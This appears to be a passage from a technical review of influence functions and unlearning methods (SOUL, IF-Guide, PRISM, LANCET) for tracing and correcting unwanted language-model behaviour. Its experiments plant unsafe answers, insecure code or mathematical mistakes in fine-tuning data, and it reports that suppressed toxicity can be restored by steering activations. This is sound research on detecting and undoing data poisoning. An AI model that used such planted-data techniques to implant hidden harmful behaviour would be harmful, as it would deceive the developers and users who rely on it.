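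In one example, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity verification and privacy. When the researchers grouped the training data by topic and added up each group's influence, ordinary influence scores gave more weight to legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence gave more weight to slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The researchers chose this single query for display, but the two methods' scores also differed more generally, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

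The advantage was less clear on real data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and used each method to select the safest examples. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when they kept very little data and better when they kept more than 10 percent. The best method overall was much simpler. It measured how strongly each training text activated the trait direction, without using gradients. A model trained on the 5 percent of the data it selected followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and its malice rating was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. The whole comparison therefore concerns a small difference.

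The simple filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while either influence method took about 20 minutes. But the filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful data were mathematical mistakes, which don't look malicious. Gradients are most useful in cases like this, where an example's effect differs from what its content suggests.

To use this method for preferences, a developer would need a direction for the outdated trait itself. Sycophancy appears in many kinds of conversation, so a developer could collect plenty of examples to find its direction. It may be harder to find a direction for "recommends old films without discussing race" that doesn't also respond to old films in general.

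### Predicting the result of retraining

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* applied the retraining check to 15 grammatical phenomena, using five models with 67 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. For each phenomenon, the researchers ranked the training sentences by influence and set aside those that directly contained the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and retrained each model with the same starting parameters and data order.

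Removing the traced sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, for every phenomenon in every model. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points on sentence pairs that the researchers had not used for the ranking. Removing the sentences traced for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3 points.

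The property check would count all these sentences as mistakes because, according to the filters, none of them directly contained the phenomenon. Yet removing them did more damage than removing sentences chosen by BM25, which shared many more words with the test sentences. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, it even did more damage than removing 60,000 direct examples. A search for sentences with the relevant property would therefore have missed much of what the models had learned from.

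These results are for large groups in small models, and they don't show that the ranking within the 60,000 is accurate. The largest losses also tended to come from phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one where the original accuracy was only 31 percent. Later tests are needed to determine whether removing traced examples changes the kinds of behaviour that developers care about.

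Predicting the effect of a single example is much harder because training is partly random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that two runs on the same data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the batches differ. If removing an example lowers a query's log-probability by 0.001 on average, but identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between one run with the example and one without it would be mostly chance. Measuring the average effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it.

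*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the researchers shuffled the training data. An example that looks unimportant in one run may therefore matter in the next. The paper proposes defining influence by how easily one can distinguish the results of many runs with the example from those of many runs without it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues likewise try to predict how the whole distribution of results depends on the data. This can reveal examples that affect the results without changing the average. Suppose every training run produces a model that gives an outdated answer half the time. After a deletion, half the runs produce a model that gives that answer 90 percent of the time, and the other half produce one that gives it 10 percent of the time. The average hasn't changed, but a developer who retrains once will get either a much better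 model or a much worse one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that influence functions arise naturally from this approach, without assuming that the loss is convex.

Random variation between full training runs matters most to developers who plan to delete examples and retrain. Developers who adjust the finished model start from known parameters, so much of this variation doesn't affect them.

### Errors in the calculation and errors in the question

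In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that these performed poorly in most settings. They propose three causes: unavoidable errors in approximating the inverse curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence, because a change in parameters does not necessarily change what the model does. They consider the last the most fundamental and recommend looking for other methods.

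Other studies support parts of this diagnosis, though not such a general conclusion. The grammar tests showed that curvature matters, but some refinements hardly affect the result. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared versions of K-FAC, adding the eigenvalue correction left the rankings almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Compressing the query gradients so that many queries fit in memory, as Grosse and colleagues had done, changed the rankings much more, and their correlations with the others were only 0.20 to 0.75. Even so, the share of relevant sentences in the top ten was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best version. This comparison used only 16 queries per rule, but it suggests that a shortcut can reorder most of a list while leaving the top results nearly as relevant.

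Deng and colleagues tested predicted effects by leaving an example out of a single training step. The starting point and data order stay the same, so any mismatch between predicted and actual effects comes from errors in the calculation. Even after they corrected for the AdamW optimizer, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.09 for an image network at a high learning rate to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a low one.

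In a small image network, nearly all the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. Because this error accumulates over the run, scores are least reliable for examples seen early in training. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the actual error in the predicted parameter change, so a developer could use them to decide which scores to distrust.

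More accurate computation won't help if an influence estimate approximates a different quantity from the one needed. A more exact inverse would have brought Bae and colleagues' estimates closer to the PBRF, but not to the result of full retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes distinguishing the target from its approximation as a major lesson of recent work. It adds that the target is more complicated when removing one example also changes the later training data, as with rollouts in reinforcement learning.

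Unfinished fine-tuning is partly a mismatch of this kind, because it matters when predicting a full retraining but not when predicting the PBRF. Li and colleagues' objection to the definition of influence also concerns the question being asked. *Concept Influence* addresses this by measuring something closer to the trait, although a stronger trait direction does not necessarily mean that the model's answer has changed.

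Comparisons between attribution methods suggest that they do not all estimate the same quantity. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used loss gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods that used the same kind of information and only weakly between methods that used different kinds. The pattern of agreement depended on the task but was similar across models, which would be surprising if the disagreements were only noise.

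Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different kinds of method perform similarly on benchmarks because they agree about which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings differ. But agreement on pairs and agreement on full rankings are less distinct than they sound. Kendall's rank correlation, one of the paper's measures for full rankings, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a correlation of 0.3 means the methods agree on 65 percent of pairs. The paper's test of pairwise agreement predicts how one method orders two examples using only the difference between the other method's scores for them, so it measures much the same thing as Kendall's correlation on a different scale.

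Agreement on 65 percent of pairs may be enough to choose a generally useful half of a dataset, but it is far too low to guarantee that two methods will rank the same hundred examples highest. If a developer deletes one method's top hundred, another method with similar benchmark results might have produced a different list.

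## How can influence scores be turned into a change in the model?

Ranking training examples by influence does not change the model. A developer who has traced an outdated answer to certain examples still has to either change the data and retrain, or change the parameters directly. Researchers have tried five main methods, which differ in how much computation they need and how accurate the influence scores have to be.

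### Deleting the examples and fine-tuning again

The simplest way is to delete the traced examples, or give them less weight, and repeat the fine-tuning from the same starting model. The developer uses the scores only to choose which examples to delete or down-weight, so errors in the predicted size of an effect do little harm as long as the right examples rank near the top. The developer must rerun that training stage and every stage after it, which requires having kept the data and the starting model. Deletion works only if the remaining data don't produce the same behaviour.

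In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce toxic language by deleting training data. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text, deleted the examples with the most influence on toxic responses, and retrained from scratch. Deleting up to 10 percent of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half reduced it by a third, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 21 percent. Many of the highest-scoring documents were mostly harmless text, so deletion also removed material the model needed.

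A better query might produce a better list. This is the idea behind PRISM, short for "Preference-aware Influence function based Data Selection Method". The "preference" in the name is the model's own, meaning how likely it is to give one response instead of another, and has nothing to do with people changing their minds. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe the behaviour with pairs of responses to the same prompt $q$, where $y^{+}$ shows the behaviour and $y^{-}$ does not. They weight each pair by:

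$$\pi_q = \frac{\bar p(y^{+}\mid q)}{\bar p(y^{+}\mid q) + \bar p(y^{-}\mid q)}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the response's probability, adjusted for length. The query's gradient is then a weighted average over the pairs:

$$\nabla f = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \pi_q\,\big[\nabla\log \bar p(y^{+}\mid q) - \nabla\log \bar p(y^{-}\mid q)\big]$$

The rest of the influence formula stays the same, with EK-FAC used to approximate the curvature. If $y^{+}$ is the outdated answer and $y^{-}$ an acceptable one, the prompts on which the model most strongly favours $y^{+}$ over $y^{-}$ receive the most weight.

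Lin and colleagues prove that, to first order, this weighting gives at least as large a gain as equal weights. However, they chose to measure the gain by the average of $-\log(1-\pi_q)$. The average of $\log \pi_q$ also rises as the model comes to favour $y^{+}$, but with that objective the best weights would be $1-\pi_q$, the exact reverse. The case for PRISM therefore depends on the experiments.

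For the main repair test, the researchers fine-tuned three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on data that were 1 to 50 percent faulty, with insecure code, mathematical mistakes or bad medical advice. They chose benchmark questions on which fine-tuning had made the answers worse, and used the answers from before and after fine-tuning as the target pairs. Then they deleted a fixed share of the highest-ranked training examples and fine-tuned again. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and data, the rate of dishonest answers fell from 57.2 to 53.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent using IF-Guide's scoring and 56.9 percent using random deletion.

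Each result comes from a single run. The percentages are consistent with a test of 274 questions, which would give each one a standard error of about 3 points. Lin and colleagues describe a separate test split only for their other experiments, so the final test probably included the questions that supplied the target pairs. But removing the weighting made the ranking worse in all eight settings they checked, which supports using it.

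The repair was least complete where the faults were most common. When half the data were faulty, deletion closed between 11 and 52 percent of the gap to a model trained only on correct data. (PRISM can also choose data to keep. When Lin and colleagues trained models on 5 percent of about 270,000 examples, its selection was best or equal best in 15 of 20 comparisons.)

### Moving the parameters without training

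The influence formula predicts how the parameters would shift if an example were gone, so a developer can simply add that shift to the finished model. For a set $S$ of traced examples, each losing a weight of $1/N$, the new parameters are:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* + \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^*)$$

Computing the parameter shift takes only one inverse-curvature product, however many examples are in the set. But the calculation must be much more accurate than it is for ranking. A ranking stays the same if every score is too small by the same factor, whereas the shift needs the right size and the right direction across billions of parameters.

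The earlier example has 100 judgements, with 80 ones, 20 zeros and a fitted value of 0.80. Deleting one zero shifts the fit by 0.0080 according to the formula, so deleting all 20 should shift it by 0.16. Refitting to the 80 ones gives 1.00, a shift of 0.20. The formula underestimates the shift because it uses the curvature of all 100 judgements, including the 20 that were deleted.

A Newton step corrects this by using the curvature of the remaining data:

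$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^* - H_{\text{rem}}^{-1}\,\nabla J_{\text{rem}}(\theta^*)$$

$J_{\text{rem}}$ is the loss summed over the remaining examples and divided by the original $N$, and $H_{\text{rem}}$ is its Hessian. In the example, the gradient is −0.16 and the curvature is 0.80, so the step is 0.20, which is exactly right.

| Change to the data | Influence formula | Newton step | Refitting |
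|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 1 zero | +0.0080 | +0.0081 | +0.0081 |
| Delete 10 zeros | +0.080 | +0.089 | +0.089 |
| Delete all 20 zeros | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Relabel all 20 zeros as ones | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Delete all 80 ones | −0.16 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Relabel all 80 ones as zeros | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

When judgements are deleted in this example, the formula underestimates the change in the fit by exactly the share of the data removed, which is 1 percent for one judgement, 20 percent for twenty and 80 percent for eighty. A broad change of preference resembles the last case, with the 80 ones as old judgements and the 20 zeros as recent ones. Deleting the first old judgement lowers the fit by 0.002, but deleting the last, when only the 20 zeros remain with it, lowers it by 0.048. The influence formula assigns 0.002 to each, so it predicts a fit of 0.64 after all 80 deletions,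 whereas refitting gives zero.

The Newton step is exact here only because the loss is a squared error, whose curvature doesn't depend on the parameters. Language models train on log-probabilities. If we fit the same judgements with a log-probability loss, using the log-odds of a "yes" as the parameter, deleting ten zeros raises the fitted log-odds by 0.69. The influence formula predicts a rise of 0.50, and one Newton step gives 0.56. A second step, with the gradient and curvature recalculated at the new point, reaches 0.69. Deleting all 20 zeros leaves only "yes" judgements, for which the best log-odds are infinite and the probability of "yes" should be 1. The influence formula gives a probability of 0.92, and a single Newton step gives 0.93.

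Newton steps also take more computation. The curvature of the loss on the remaining data changes with every deletion, so a developer can't estimate it once and reuse it. Solving for the step directly takes on the order of $p^3$ operations for a model with $p$ parameters. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore approximates the step with conjugate gradients.

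Much of the interest in Newton steps comes from privacy law, where someone may demand that a company remove their data and be able to prove it. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) credits Sekhari and colleagues with a procedure that takes one Newton step and then adds random noise to the parameters. With enough noise, nobody can reliably tell the result from a model trained without the data. But choosing the amount of noise requires a bound on the error left after the Newton step. The analysis in *Error Accumulation* assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which is not true of a language model's loss.

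The direct shift did almost nothing on an actual language model. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make it forget 400 of the question-answer pairs, a tenth of the set. The influence update lowered its accuracy on those questions from 85.25 to 84.25 percent. In the toy example, deleting a tenth of the data makes the prediction only a tenth too small, so the size of the deletion can't be the main problem. Jia and colleagues blame the approximations, including the one for the curvature, and the use of a single update, which leaves no chance to correct errors. Memorisation may also play a part, since an example that the model already fits almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero.

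Other papers apply the direct shift to narrower systems. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) derives it for recommender systems built on language models, but acknowledges that the parameters of these systems may be only a local optimum. *Delete and Retain* (2025) uses a single curvature-based update to remove a whole class of documents from a text classifier. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) also continues work on the curvature-based approach for language models.

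### Raising the loss on the traced examples

Gradient ascent, a form of unlearning, reverses the sign of the usual training step so that the model becomes less likely to give the traced responses. It takes little compute because it uses a few hundred examples and a short run from the finished model. It doesn't require predicting how far the parameters should move, but it has no natural stopping point, because a log-probability can fall without limit. The loss on the traced examples can keep rising long after the model has stopped giving those responses.

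Developers usually add a second term that keeps the loss low on a sample of data worth retaining, a combination known as gradient difference. Jia and colleagues noticed that the influence update has the same form as a Newton step upwards on the examples to forget. They proposed second-order unlearning, or SOUL, which takes many small steps of this kind instead of one large one. It uses Sophia, an optimizer that estimates a separate curvature for each parameter and ignores how parameters interact:

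$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max(\gamma h_t,\,\varepsilon)},\,1\right)$$

Here $m_t$ and $h_t$ are running averages of the gradient and the curvature, $\gamma$ scales the curvature, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The clipping keeps any parameter from moving too far where the curvature is close to zero. For the examples to forget, the step goes in the opposite direction.

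The table shows the TOFU results. A good method lowers the values in the first column and preserves those in the second. The rows on replaced answers show a different approach, which trains the model on refusals such as "I don't know".

| Method | Accuracy on answers to forget (%) | Accuracy on answers to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.25 | 85.75 |
| One influence update | 84.25 | 86.00 |
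| Gradient ascent | 66.25 | 63.25 |
| Gradient difference, ordinary optimizer | 72.75 | 76.50 |
| Gradient difference, SOUL | 10.25 | 72.25 |
| Replaced answers, ordinary optimizer | 37.00 | 82.75 |
| Replaced answers, SOUL | 28.75 | 82.75 |

SOUL took about as long as ordinary optimization, between 30 and 35 minutes, so estimating the curvature adds almost no time. But the low score for gradient difference with SOUL makes the method look better than it is. When asked about an author it was meant to forget, the model printed a row of brackets. On one question about an author it was meant to remember, it began the correct sentence and then switched to brackets too. A model retrained without the 400 examples would presumably have answered in English. Nonsense may be acceptable when the goal is privacy, but someone who asks about *Gone with the Wind* needs a better answer than the old one.

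Jia and colleagues tested models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and knew in advance which examples to unlearn, so their results do not show whether the change to the model would work on examples selected with an influence function. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) combines the two ideas by first applying an influence-based update to LoRA adapters and then training with Sophia. For LANCET, Zhang and colleagues train on pairs of examples with opposite influence scores instead of using gradient ascent, because gradient ascent easily damages a model.

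### Replacing what the examples teach

When people have reversed a judgement, the developer often knows what the model should say now. The developer can then switch the label or write a new response, and either repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected data or train the finished model a little further on the corrected examples. The main extra work is supplying the new answers, and the approach assumes that those answers are what people now want.

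Influence functions can predict the effect of a replacement too. Replacing $z$ with $z'$ removes one example and adds another, so the predicted shift is the difference between their two effects:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta^* \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}(z';\theta^*) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta^*)\big]$$

The effect on a query is likewise the influence score of $z'$ minus that of $z$, divided by $N$. Among the 100 judgements, the gradient is 0.80 for a zero and −0.20 for a one. Relabelling a zero as a one therefore shifts the fit by 0.01, and relabelling all 20 zeros shifts it by 0.20. Refitting gives the same results. The formula stays exact even when all 80 ones become zeros, because the number of judgements and the curvature of each stay the same.

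This advantage is smaller in a language model. A rewritten response is a different text with its own curvature, and if the model assigns it a very low probability, its gradient is large and the assumption of a small change becomes less reliable. The earlier error also returns with log-probabilities. Relabelling ten zeros raises the fitted log-odds by 0.81, but the formula predicts 0.63. Still, replacement keeps the dataset from shrinking. When most of a dataset is out of date, that matters more than the formula's accuracy, because a developer who deletes four-fifths of the conversations will also lose whatever else they taught.

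The formula also lets a developer compare several replacements before training on any of them. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) uses this idea to choose substitute labels for the examples to be unlearned, looking for labels predicted to lower the loss on the data to be kept.

Jia and colleagues' tests on toxic language give some evidence that replacement works better than raising the loss for changing a habit. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model started with an average toxicity score of 0.103 on one set of prompts. Gradient difference barely changed this score with either optimizer. Training on replacement answers lowered it to 0.079 with the ordinary optimizer and 0.044 with SOUL, and the model's general abilities hardly changed.

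### Suppressing examples during training

Influence scores can also be used to change how a model learns from its data. After deletion did little to reduce toxicity, Coalson and colleagues kept the harmful text in the training data and penalised the model for predicting it.

Their method, IF-Guide, first improves the scores. It subtracts each example's influence on harmless responses from its influence on toxic ones, so that common words and punctuation mostly cancel out. It also scores every token separately, which is possible because the loss on a document is a sum over its tokens. A program then ranks the documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high those scores are. Working down the list, it marks the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours until it has marked 2 percent of the training data. Training then minimises:

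$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

$T$ is the set of marked tokens. The first sum is the ordinary loss on all other tokens, and the second raises the loss on the marked tokens with strength $\lambda = 1$. This is gradient ascent again, but 98 percent of the training is ordinary, which helps keep the model fluent.

To measure toxicity, the researchers generated 25 short continuations of each prompt, scored them from 0 to 1 with a classifier, and averaged the highest scores across prompts. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained normally scored 0.585. The score fell to 0.375 when the training data was filtered with the same classifier, to 0.437 with DPO, and to 0.118 with IF-Guide. But IF-Guide also raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2 and lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a story passage from 51 to 46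 percent. The researchers had also used the classifier to choose the toxic queries for the influence scores, which favours IF-Guide, but toxicity still fell from 0.548 to 0.245 when measured with a second classifier trained to detect subtler hostility.

Someone with an outdated model wants to avoid training from scratch, so the fine-tuning results matter more here. Coalson and colleagues continued training six finished models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on up to 800 million more tokens with the same penalty. Toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.7, while perplexity rose by at most 6.5 percent. About 400 million tokens were enough for most of the effect. That is a tenth of the tokens used in the original training for the models they had trained themselves, and 0.13 percent for the two largest.

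Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model initially took 145 hours on one H100 processor. Using Pythia-160M to score data for larger models, with lower numerical precision and batching, cut this to 7.5 hours. The choice of scoring model changed the final toxicity by at most 0.044.

IF-Guide may suppress toxic behaviour without removing it. Coalson and colleagues found the direction in the 1-billion-parameter model's activations that separates toxic from harmless prompts. When they pushed the activations backwards along this direction, toxicity rose to its maximum of 1.0, which suggests that the model had learned what to avoid and was actively suppressing it. Adversarial prompts drew toxic text from a smaller IF-Guide model about half as often as from an ordinary model.

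Penalising tokens suits toxicity because the offending words appear in the text. It also suits some outdated preferences, such as the use of a term that has become an insult. It does not suit the old recommendation of *Gone with the Wind*, whose fault is omitting race. Every token in that recommendation is harmless, and penalising "timeless classic" would only teach the model to praise the film in other words.

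## How does LANCET correct a model, and what did its tests show?

LANCET uses an influence function to find the training examples behind an unwanted behaviour, then gives the finished model an extra round of training on them. Zhang and colleagues posted the method as a preprint in December 2024 and published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in April 2025. The AAAI version leaves out the correction tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of their three models, and the step that groups similar queries.

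A developer starts with a set of queries taken from the model's unwanted responses. LANCET then uses LinFAC to score training examples against these queries. It trains the model further to make the responses in the highest-scoring examples less likely and those in the lowest-scoring examples more likely.

### Scoring a block of layers at once

EK-FAC estimates the curvature separately for each linear layer. A standard MLP block has two such layers: one expands the $D$ numbers that represent a token to about $4D$, and the other reduces them to $D$ again. LinFAC ignores what happens in between and treats the whole block as a single linear layer with $D$ inputs and $D$ outputs. Its gradient for a training example $z$ is:

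$$\hat g(z) = \sum_t a_t \otimes \nabla_{s_t}\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)$$

Here $a_t$ is the block's input at token $t$, $s_t$ is its output, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. The formula gives the gradient one would get by adding a plain linear layer alongside the block, though the model doesn't contain this layer.

As in K-FAC, two small matrices stand in for the full curvature, but LinFAC builds them from whole texts instead of single tokens:

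$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \bar a_n \bar a_n^{\top}, \qquad \hat S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} d_n d_n^{\top}$$

For text $n$, $\bar a_n$ is the average of the block's inputs over all tokens, and $d_n$ is the sum of the gradients at its outputs. If $\hat q$ is the query's gradient in the same form as $\hat g$, the influence score is:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\hat q^{\top}\,(\hat A \otimes \hat S + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\hat g(z)$$

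LinFAC needs less computation than EK-FAC because its matrices are smaller. Zhang and colleagues count about $170D^3$ operations per block to invert and apply the curvature with EK-FAC, and $4D^3$ with LinFAC. LinFAC was also faster in their timings.

Zhang and colleagues argue that using whole texts also makes the scores more accurate, because EK-FAC treats tokens as independent. EK-FAC does this only partly, since its eigenvalue correction already uses the gradient of the whole sequence. LinFAC also introduces its own error. For example, suppose a text has two tokens, and an input to the block is 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while an output gradient is 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The true gradient for the weight connecting that input to that output is 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1. LinFAC's curvature estimate instead multiplies the average input, 0.5, by the summed output gradient,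 0, which gives 0.

The researchers tested LinFAC by checking how well it ranked unsafe examples planted in the training data. It did about as well as EK-FAC or better on all three datasets. They did not compare its scores with the results of retraining, so the test shows that LinFAC can find unsafe text, but not that it accurately measures each example's effect.

Before this scoring, LANCET uses TF-IDF to select 100 training examples that share words with the query, presumably 100 for each query or group of queries. Grosse and colleagues kept 10,000, so LANCET is more likely to miss influential examples that share few words with the query.

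### Why similar queries are grouped

The preprint adds a step in which a clustering algorithm sorts the queries into groups (ten, for example) and the program averages the gradients within each group. This reduces the number of calculations and fixes a fault in the scores.

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so making one response more likely makes others less likely. Suppose someone asks how to make money illegally and the query is an answer about robbing a bank. A training example about drug trafficking may get a negative score because it makes the bank robbery answer less likely. LANCET would then count the drug trafficking example as a good influence and train the model towards it. Zhang and colleagues did find harmful examples among those with negative scores. The problem disappeared when they averaged over related queries.

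On new prompts, grouping lowered the harmfulness of the corrected model's answers from 0.657 to 0.587 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the query prompts, harmfulness was slightly higher with grouping (0.616 versus 0.581), but the difference is close to the variation between runs.

Outdated preferences would produce the same fault. If the query is an old-fashioned recommendation of *Gone with the Wind*, an equally old-fashioned recommendation of *Casablanca* could get a negative score only because it recommends a competing film. A group of queries about several films would help if the developer knows which films to include.

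### The training objective

Zhang and colleagues call their training method influence-driven Bregman optimization (IBO). It minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{COR}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$, their values before the correction. The objective has the same structure as the one that defines the proximal Bregman response function, except that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{COR}}$ replaces the small extra weight on one example.

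This correction term works on pairs of training examples. One member, $z^{+}$, has a positive influence score, so it promotes the unwanted behaviour, and the other, $z^{-}$, has a negative score. Let $r(z)$ be the change in the log-probability of an example's response since the correction began. With the sign chosen to weaken a behaviour, the term is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COR}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\mathcal{I}_f(z^{+})\,r(z^{+}) + \mathcal{I}_f(z^{-})\,r(z^{-})\big)\Big]$$

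The researchers first divide all scores by the largest absolute score, so that they lie between −1 and 1. Training lowers the term by making the expression inside $\sigma$ more negative. This makes the response in $z^{+}$ less likely and the one in $z^{-}$ more likely, and examples with larger scores have more effect. High-scoring examples are the most likely to enter the pairs, because the researchers select examples by comparing each score with a threshold from a heavy-tailed distribution. A simpler alternative is to take a fixed number of examples from the top and bottom of the ranking.

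Zhang and colleagues base this training on the derivation of DPO, with the reversed influence score as the reward, but it doesn't carry over exactly. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so a quantity that depends only on the prompt cancels out. LANCET's pairs can have different prompts, so that quantity may not cancel. In the paper's worked case, the query is a refusal to help someone get away with a crime. The highest-scoring example is a refusal to help with a hate crime, and the lowest-scoring is advice on framing someone else for a crime. The researchers acknowledge that such a pair differs from an ordinary human preference, and defend it by saying that the training works.

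The formula also differs from DPO in a way that could make training less stable. Suppose the two scores are 0.8 and −0.5, and training has lowered the log-probability of the first response by 5 and raised that of the second by 2. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then −5. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as training separates its two responses, and here it would drop from 0.5 to 0.007. With the formula as printed in both versions of the paper, it rises from 0.5 to 0.993. Training therefore keeps pushing the two responses apart, and the term has no minimum. Gradient ascent, which Zhang and colleagues say IBO avoids, has the same weakness. Their code may differ from the printed formula. If it doesn't, only the other two terms and the choice of when to stop keep training from going too far.

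The divergence term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}$, applies to training examples that were not selected as influential. It penalises changes in the probability of their responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho - \log\rho - 1\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta^s}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when a response's probability is unchanged, but it can be much larger for a rise than for an equal fall. If the log-probability rises by 5, the penalty is 142, compared with only 4 if it falls by 5. The term is meant to prevent forgetting, so one would expect falls to matter more.

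LANCET's objective can only move the model towards responses that are already in its training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a 2006 review of *Gone with the Wind* that gives it ten out of ten and a 2024 review that gives it one out of ten for romanticising a brutal era. LANCET can use the newer review only because someone has already added it to the training set.

### Planted unsafe answers in place of outdated ones

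Zhang and colleagues found no dataset that contained both outdated examples and the behaviours they had caused, so they used unsafe answers instead. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on safe conversations mixed with a small number of unsafe ones, then tried to correct it. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on the safe conversations alone.

LANCET's tests used Llama 3.1 8B with Safe RLHF, a collection of conversations with safety labels. The training set had 39,819 safe examples and 1,890 unsafe ones (4.5 percent unsafe). The tests also used Llama 2 7B and OPT 2.7B, an older open model from Meta, with BeaverTails (10 percent unsafe) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2 percent unsafe).

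The researchers chose as queries the prompts whose answers had become the most harmful after training on the mixed data. They took these prompts from the same clusters of similar text as the planted examples. This makes tracing easier than it would normally be, because the examples TF-IDF is meant to find are likely to share words with the queries.

An existing cost model scored the answers for harmfulness and an existing reward model scored them for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 92 query prompts and 91 prompts not used in the correction, with the spread over three runs. The two Bregman unlearning rows are for a gradient ascent method that uses the same kind of penalties as IBO but no pairs.

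| Model | Harmfulness, query prompts | Harmfulness, unseen prompts | Helpfulness, unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.784 ± 0.043 | 0.723 ± 0.056 | 0.474 |
| Retrained on safe data only | 0.608 ± 0.037 | 0.630 ± 0.042 | 0.449 |
| SFT on corrected answers | 0.657 ± 0.028 | 0.727 ± 0.038 | 0.478 |
| DPO on corrected answers | 0.622 ± 0.051 | 0.717 ± 0.058 | 0.481 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.157 ± 0.021 | 0.104 ± 0.018 | 0.035 |
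| Bregman unlearning, examples from TF-IDF | 0.757 ± 0.027 | 0.724 ± 0.039 | 0.438 |
| Bregman unlearning, examples from EK-FAC | 0.685 ± 0.041 | 0.683 ± 0.047 | 0.472 |
| LANCET | 0.616 ± 0.029 | 0.587 ± 0.035 | 0.510 |

On the query prompts, LANCET, DPO and retraining gave nearly the same harmfulness. On unseen prompts, LANCET lowered harmfulness by 0.136, while DPO hardly changed it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on corrected answers may not fully undo the effect of harmful data. Another possible explanation is that DPO had much less training data. Its corrections covered only the prompts with undesirable answers, apparently at most the 92 queries, whereas LANCET trained on related examples from a set of more than 40,000. A fairer comparison would have trained DPO on corrected answers to the prompts that LANCET had found.

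The researchers call the unseen prompts out-of-distribution, but took them from the same datasets as the training examples. The results therefore show that the correction carries over to other prompts of the same kind.

The retrained model is another reason for caution. Retraining without any of the planted examples lowered harmfulness on the unseen prompts by only 0.093, so most of the 0.723 had other causes. LANCET lowered it further, although the gap between the two models is small relative to the variation between runs. If the gap is real, LANCET undid the damage from the planted examples and also made the model safer in general. One might expect this from training that favours safe responses over unsafe ones, however the responses were chosen.

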